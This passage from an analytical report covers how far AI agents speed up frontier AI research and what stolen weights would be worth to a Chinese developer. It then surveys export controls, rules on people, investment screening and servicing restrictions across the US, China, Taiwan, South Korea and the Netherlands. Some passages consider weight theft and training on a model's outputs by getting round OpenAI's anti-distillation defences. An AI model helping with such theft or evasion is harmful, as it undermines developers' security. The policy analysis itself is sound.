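| Writing code to run models for users | 25 |

Much of Meta's OPT-175B logbook is about watching a training run, and AI models can evidently now do most of that work. The remaining fifth may matter more than its size suggests, because one unnoticed fault, like the repeated random numbers at Hugging Face, can spoil weeks of training. Agents did worst at writing the code that runs models for users, which a thief with stolen weights would need first. This weakness is a small obstacle for China, since good free software for running models already exists and Chinese engineers are very capable in this area.

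Judgement about what to try has mostly stayed with people. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that agents are still weak at planning experiments and that work that looks finished often contains mistakes. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026) reports that the researchers who did the first stage of training for GPT-6 Astra, released in September, credited people with all of its central ideas. For GPT-6.2 Astra, two months later, they had developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one researcher credited Codex with key insights. Another had no confidence that people would keep their advantage for long.

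OpenAI's success rates are estimates, and it warns that they may have risen partly because researchers changed which tasks they delegate. The rates are also for agents working inside OpenAI with access to its code, tools and documents, so the same weights would do less well elsewhere. A thief would want both the weights and the files, much as CXMT seems to have needed both Park's notes and the engineers who could read them.

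### What would the stolen skill be worth?

The best outside estimate of how much AI speeds up this work comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks looking at Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models 1.9 times as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI.

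If so, AI alone raised the pace to about

1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72

times the earlier one. A developer with no AI help that stole such a model and used it as well as Anthropic does would make about ten months' progress in six months, a gain of four months. METR's range gives gains of between two and nine months. The true range is wider, because the estimated acceleration falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies.

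Chinese developers have their own agents, so they would gain less than this. But a model six months behind may be much less useful for research. By Anthropic's own measure, Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. "Led" means that the model could do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. Some of the increase must come from better tools and from staff learning to delegate, and a thief would not get either of these with the weights.

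Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it "could accelerate other AI developers". The company may just have been cautious, but it evidently believes rivals could use a written account of its research without the people who did it.

Customers can also rent some of this research skill, which a company once had to hire. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's statement that GPT-6.2 Astra is its first public model to reach the "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, which OpenAI defines as roughly as helpful as giving every researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. OpenAI does not offer its models in China, and it strengthened its defences against distillation with this release. A Chinese developer that got round both barriers could collect examples of the model doing research and train its own model on them.

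Research agents need a lot of computing power. At OpenAI's list prices, its median researcher used $2,400 worth a day in October, and the heaviest tenth used at least $23,000. If the 200 or so researchers named on DeepSeek's papers each used the median amount every day, it would cost about $175 million a year. The owner of the weights would spend less than that on chips and electricity, but the agents also launch experiments, which need more chips. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up for three months to keep their agents. The median answers were 40 percent of their team's staff or, in a separate question, 30 percent of its computing power, so they apparently find computing power harder to give up than staff. A Chinese laboratory with a tenth of the computing power would have to divide it between running the agents and running the experiments they propose.

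## Can governments stop know-how from moving?

Britain banned its artisans from emigrating for more than a century but found the ban hard to enforce. Governments now have more tools, and they use different ones for different kinds of knowledge. As Alfaro and colleagues explain, export controls on goods and files mainly restrict explicit knowledge, while rules on people restrict tacit knowledge. Investors usually gain organisational knowledge by buying a stake in a firm, so governments restrict it by screening investments.

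| Kind of knowledge | What governments control | American examples | Chinese examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit | Goods and files | Licences to export chipmaking machines and AI chips | Draft controls on 23 AI technologies |
| Tacit | People | Deemed-export rule, US-person rule | Reported travel limits on AI researchers |
| Organisational | Investments | Screening of foreign buyers and of American investment in China | Order to undo Meta's purchase of Manus |

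In practice the categories overlap. A company that buys another also gets its documents and often its staff, so blocking a takeover can protect all three kinds of knowledge. But it doesn't stop an engineer from resigning and taking their know-how elsewhere.

The United States screens Chinese buyers far more heavily than their share of foreign investment would suggest. Alfaro and colleagues measure the intensity of screening as

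I = (country's share of screening notices) / (country's share of foreign investment)

A country with 1 percent of the investment and 20 percent of the notices would score 20. Between 2010 and 2024, China scored between 14 and 60, and America's allies scored between 1.1 and 1.9. In January 2025 the United States also began restricting American investment in Chinese companies that work on chips, quantum technology or AI, because investors often bring advice and contacts along with their money.

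The United States also briefly had a rule on exporting AI model weights. In January 2025, as part of a much broader rule on AI exports, the Biden administration announced that companies would need a licence to export the weights of the most powerful unpublished models. In May the Trump administration said it would not enforce the broader rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress* lists that decision among the year's achievements.

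### Foreigners in American laboratories

Under American law, a company can export technology without sending anything abroad. Showing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner in the United States counts as an export to that person's country, called a deemed export. A firm may therefore need the same licence to show a controlled design to a Chinese engineer in Texas as to send it to Shanghai.

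The deemed export rule does not apply to permanent residents or naturalised citizens, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed exports*. For someone with more than one foreign nationality, the most recent one usually counts, so an engineer who leaves Iran and becomes a Canadian citizen is normally treated as Canadian. Published information and university research intended for publication are also exempt. A licence application can list the documents an employee will see, but it can hardly list everything the employee will learn from colleagues over several years.

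When the United States imposed sweeping controls on AI chips and advanced chipmaking in October 2022, it exempted deemed exports. According to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *BIS’ Export License Approval Process Reduces Risk of Threats* (2024), officials had decided that access to foreign talent helped national security more than the risk of theft harmed it. The inspector general did not dispute this, but criticised the Bureau of Industry and Security for relying on companies to monitor their own staff, with no programme to check whether they did it well. Most of the public comments the bureau requested supported the exemption. Companies said that without it they would have to remove experienced employees from their work. The exemption was still in the bureau's rules in February 2025.

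Licences for other controlled technology can take a long time. In a survey by the US-China Business Council, a business group, 35 percent of companies complained of delays in getting deemed-export licences (*Stagnated US export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China*, 2026).

### Americans in Chinese chip plants

The October 2022 controls included a rule about people, but it applied to Americans working with Chinese chipmakers. Under this US-person rule, citizens and permanent residents need a licence to help a Chinese plant make advanced chips, even if all the machines and documents come from other countries. A plant counts as advanced if, for example, it makes processors of 14 or 16 nanometres and below, or flash memory with at least 128 layers. Before these controls, the United States had used such rules mainly for weapons of mass destruction and missiles.

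The Code of Federal Regulations' *Restrictions on specific activities of “U.S. persons”* requires a licence for three kinds of help: authorising a delivery, making it, and servicing what was delivered. Export law counts software and technology as items, so emailing a process recipe could break the rule just as shipping a machine could. Clerical staff are exempt. So are Americans who work for companies from the United States or listed friendly countries, unless a Chinese company holds a majority stake. These exemptions mean the rule now mostly affects Americans employed by Chinese companies, and the government normally refuses them licences.

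The original version had no such exemption for employees of allied companies, and it disrupted the industry within days. Gordon (2022), in *Biden’s chip controls may force Chinese-Americans working in China’s semiconductor firms*, reported that ASML told its American staff to stop dealing with Chinese customers. Naura, a Chinese maker of chip machinery, told its American employees to stop research. Lam Research and KLA, two American machine makers, withdrew engineers from Chinese plants, including plants run by the flash-memory maker YMTC, according to the South China Morning Post. The China Project's *Your phones and cars aren’t going to work the same* (2022) adds that CXMT and SMIC also lost American support staff, and that Lam expected the controls to cost it up to $2.5 billion in 2023.

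TechSpot's *The US is allowing some Americans to continue working* reports that YMTC asked employees with American citizenship or green cards to leave, although the US government let some Americans keep working for Chinese chip companies. An executive told Caixin, in an article published by Sixth Tone, that Chinese-Americans held many key technical positions in the industry. Some gave up their American citizenship. Gerald Yin, who had worked at Intel, Lam and Applied Materials before founding the Chinese chip equipment maker AMEC, was listed as a Chinese citizen in the company's annual report in 2025.

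Nobody has published a reliable count of how many people left, so it is hard to say how much know-how China lost. Its two best-known chipmakers recovered quickly. In 2023 SMIC's 7-nanometre chip appeared in a Huawei phone, and CXMT reached mass production with a process on par with the one stolen from Samsung. The rule did not cover many of the people these companies needed most. Liang Mong-song, who led SMIC's progress, is Taiwanese, and CXMT's experts in Samsung's process were Korean.

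### Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands

Taiwan and South Korea have laws that depend more on what people know than on their nationality. Under a 2022 Taiwanese law, anyone who steals a "national core key technology" for China faces 5 to 12 years in prison. The first official list, in December 2023, contained 22 technologies, including know-how for making chips of 14 nanometres and below. People who work on such a technology with substantial government funding need permission to visit China, in some cases for up to three years after they leave the job. The law also covers leaks to friendly countries, and prosecutors first used it against people accused of passing TSMC's 2-nanometre data to a Japanese supplier.

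Taiwan bars Chinese companies from recruiting there without permission, and in 2021 its government told job agencies to remove advertisements for work in China. Recruiters have found ways around these rules. In March 2025, Taiwanese investigators said they were looking into 11 Chinese companies and accused SMIC of recruiting through a business that posed as a Samoan company.

South Korea has protected "national core technologies" by law since 2007, and the list has more than 70 entries. A company needs government approval to export a listed technology that it developed with public money, and must notify the government about exports of the others. Since July 2025, people who leak a listed technology abroad have faced fines of up to 6.5 billion won (about $4.7 million) as well as at least three years in prison, and brokers who arrange a leak can go to prison too. A separate 2022 law lets companies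 sign contracts with designated experts that bar them from joining foreign competitors for a time. The company can then ask the government for the expert's travel records.

Employers can also go to court. In 2024 a Seoul court ordered a former SK hynix engineer to stop working for Micron, an American company, or pay 10 million won a day. The order lasted only until his non-compete agreement expired a few months later. That may be long enough to protect a product about to go on sale, but it is hardly long enough to protect an engineer's judgement about what to try next.

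In 2025 the Dutch government published a draft bill that would require background checks on researchers and master's students before they get access to sensitive knowledge in certain fields at universities and research institutes. An estimated 8,000 people a year would be checked. Checks based on nationality could face legal problems, since in 2012 the Dutch Supreme Court ruled against regulations that had kept Iranians out of certain nuclear courses and sites.

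The bill would not have stopped the Shenzhen project from hiring retired ASML engineers, because they had worked for a company. Screening people early in their careers also cannot predict who will accept a signing bonus decades later. Reuters reported that European privacy law limits ASML's ability to track former employees.

### Who may repair the machines?

Chip machines need regular maintenance, so their makers' engineers keep bringing know-how into a plant long after the sale. American machine makers are barred from servicing advanced Chinese plants, but the Dutch company ASML and the Japanese company Tokyo Electron can still do so, as ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* explains. CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority* finds that allied governments generally have the power to introduce at least some controls on chips and chip machinery, so the difference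 is partly that they are less willing than the United States to impose them.

The MATCH Act, which members of both American parties introduced in April 2026, aims to remove this difference. It would give allies time to adopt similar controls, then apply American law to foreign companies' machines if those allies did not. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports that allies would have 150 days, while Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised* reports eight months. The bill would also cover most of the DUV machines that ASML can still sell to China.

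As introduced, the bill would have ended servicing of machines already there. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional negotiators have since softened this, so that companies would need American permission instead. On 3 December the last of the lawmakers whose approval was needed agreed to attach the bill to the annual defence bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, but had not yet passed this one when Eastland reported.

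Hindustan Times cites an estimate that Chinese plants have at least 340 DUV machines, more than twice as many as at the end of 2023. Without maintenance, the machines would lose accuracy, and SMIC can tolerate little loss of accuracy when it exposes the same layer several times. Restricting servicing would therefore be much better than another ban on sales, because it would affect machines that China has already bought.

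However, China might gain the know-how faster under a complete ban. A lithography veteran, quoted under a pseudonym in Hindustan Times, thinks Shanghai Aishengna, the Chinese DUV maker, would probably take over the machines. It could hire ASML's local staff, dismantle the machines and collect their data. ASML would also no longer see what Chinese plants can do. A licence requirement avoids some of these problems, because officials can allow routine repairs and refuse help with the most advanced plants.

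ASML earns an estimated $1 billion to $1.5 billion a year from servicing machines in China, and IO+ estimates that up to $9 billion in total sales is at risk. The Dutch government opposes the bill. Foreign companies that obey it could also break Chinese law, because under decrees adopted in 2026, China can heavily penalize companies that break contracts to comply with foreign sanctions.

### China's own restrictions

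China used to worry mainly about getting foreign know-how, but it now has some of its own to protect. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that the authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States. The authorities feared the travellers might reveal secrets, or the Americans might detain one of them as a bargaining chip. People who went anyway had to report their plans beforehand and brief officials when they returned. Other reports said some DeepSeek employees had to hand in their passports. The instructions seem to be informal, so outsiders don't know how many people they affect.

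In October 2025 China announced a rule much like the US-person rule. Chinese citizens would need permission to help foreigners mine or process rare earths, a group of metals whose production China dominates. China suspended the rule a month later during a trade truce with the United States.

China has also used investment screening to block an American purchase of an AI company. Manus, which makes an AI agent, started in China and moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025. That December, Meta agreed to buy it for more than $2 billion. The Chinese government opened a review and, according to the Financial Times, barred two of the founders from leaving the country. In April 2026 it prohibited the purchase and told the companies to undo it. Meta can return shares and perhaps code under such an order, but its engineers will still know anything they learned from Manus's staff in the meantime.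 The order's main effect may be on other founders, who now know that the Chinese government can block a sale even after a company moves to Singapore. Some may leave China earlier, before they have built anything the government would want to review.

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the controls would apply to running a restricted model abroad, but would not apply to giving foreigners access through a website, app or programming interface. The draft exempts technology already made public through papers or open-source releases, and offers simpler licences for open-source exports. The ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one purpose of the controls was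 to prevent misuse. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance.

The exemptions cover most of what foreigners now get from Chinese developers. Anyone could still download the weights of Kimi K3 or read DeepSeek's papers. The draft would have more effect on unpublished methods and on companies that want to move a whole team and its technology abroad, as Manus did. It would also give the government a legal basis to stop open releases later, if Chinese models took the lead.

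### What controls have done so far

Controls on goods can push the targeted country to develop its own know-how. In 2007 the United States restricted exports to China of civilian products with military uses. Liu and co-authors, whose study Alfaro and colleagues review, found that affected Chinese firms then spent 49.1 percent more on research, patented 41.3 percent more and had 30.4 percent more active inventors. The increase extended to technologies that the rule did not restrict.

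The increase in research does not prove that the firms succeeded. Some of the money presumably went on reinventing things they used to buy, and patent counts are unreliable in China, where government targets have led to a rush of filings at the end of the year. The rise in the number of inventors is stronger evidence, because people who work on a problem for years acquire tacit knowledge that they would not have gained by buying components. Something similar seems to be happening with chipmaking tools. Hindustan Times cites an estimate that Chinese suppliers' share of tool sales in China rose from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026.

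Cao and co-authors found evidence to the contrary when they studied Chinese companies on the American entity list, which names foreign organisations that American firms may not supply without a licence. Patenting by these companies fell, and the fall came entirely from those that had previously collaborated with Americans. Both this result and Liu's could hold if goods are easier to replace than colleagues. But the studies cover different firms and periods, so the contrast between them is only suggestive.

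Controls also hurt the companies that have to obey them. Crosignani and co-authors found that American suppliers of the targeted Chinese firms lost sales and market value, while their Chinese customers found other sources. A 2024 version of the study, from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, estimated that the suppliers' shares fell by 2.5 percent when the government announced the controls, a total loss of $130 billion. The fall in share prices reflects only what investors expected the suppliers to lose. Lower sales also leave the suppliers with less money for research and, in an industry that learns by doing, less experience.

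The general climate of suspicion has probably done the United States the most harm. Flynn and co-authors found that as tensions rose, ethnically Chinese students became 15 percent less likely to enter American doctoral programmes. The productivity of ethnically Chinese researchers already in the United States fell by 8 to 11 percent, and scientists in China cited American work less. Gordon reports that more than 1,400 Chinese academics gave up their American affiliations in 2021, 22 percent more than the year before.

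That was during the China Initiative, a Justice Department programme that investigated scientists suspected of passing technology to China. The government ended it in 2022 because it was seen as unfairly targeting people of Chinese origin. None of the figures isolates the effect of any one rule, because the pandemic and tighter visa rules came in the same years.

Chinese controls have provoked the same kind of response. Another study by Alfaro found that when China restricted exports of rare earths, inventors in other countries worked harder on ways to use less of them.

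### Guard the knowledge or keep the people?

The best argument for guarding knowledge more closely is that a small leak can be very valuable. Park's 12 pages of notes seem to have saved CXMT a great deal of trial and error, and a single file contains all of a trained AI model's abilities. Protecting a few such documents and files need not affect most researchers. Lohn recommends compulsory security standards for large AI developers, perhaps those with annual revenue of at least $500 million, a threshold California already uses. If Congress doesn't pass a law, he suggests that the government could model security directives on those it issued for railways and pipelines. He also points out that it is unclear whether existing American law prohibits distilling a rival's model.

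The main cost of guarding comes from restrictions on people, which can drive away the researchers a country depends on. MacroPolo, an American think tank, found that 38 percent of the top AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 had taken their first degree in China. If their output fell by the 8 to 11 percent that Flynn and co-authors found, the loss to American AI research would be

0.38 × 0.08 ≈ 3 percent to 0.38 × 0.11 ≈ 4 percent

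of its output, or about 11 to 15 days' work a year. To preserve the American lead, the restrictions would have to cost China at least that much progress every year. This assumes that AI researchers would react like scientists in general. It also leaves out the students who never come, whose absence would matter more over time.

The alternative is to attract talented people, keep them and try to stay ahead. A researcher who stays in California adds to American know-how and is not available to a Chinese laboratory. The United States lost Qian Xuesen, a rocket scientist who helped to found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California. In 1950 the American government took away his security clearance because it suspected him of being a communist. It then kept him in the country for five years, partly so that his knowledge would go out of date. His judgement had lost little of its value when the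 government let him go to China, where he led the missile programme.

Training more foreign experts carries some security risk, because more of them can take their knowledge elsewhere. TSMC trained many of the engineers who later worked for SMIC. The risk is greatest when rivals are advanced enough to use whatever they learn, as Chinese AI developers are. But most experts stay, as nearly nine in ten Chinese-born AI researchers at American institutions did between 2019 and 2025.

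A government can guard files strictly and restrict people lightly, which is roughly what Lohn recommends. Tight control of a model's weights slows the staff who work with them, but it applies to everyone regardless of origin, so it gives Chinese researchers less reason to leave than restrictions on people would.

Permanent residence also helps keep know-how from leaving the United States. Once a Chinese engineer in California has a green card, an employer no longer needs a deemed-export licence to teach the engineer, but the engineer needs a licence to help SMIC make advanced chips. The engineer can still give up the green card and go, as Yin gave up his citizenship, but would lose the right to live and work in the United States.
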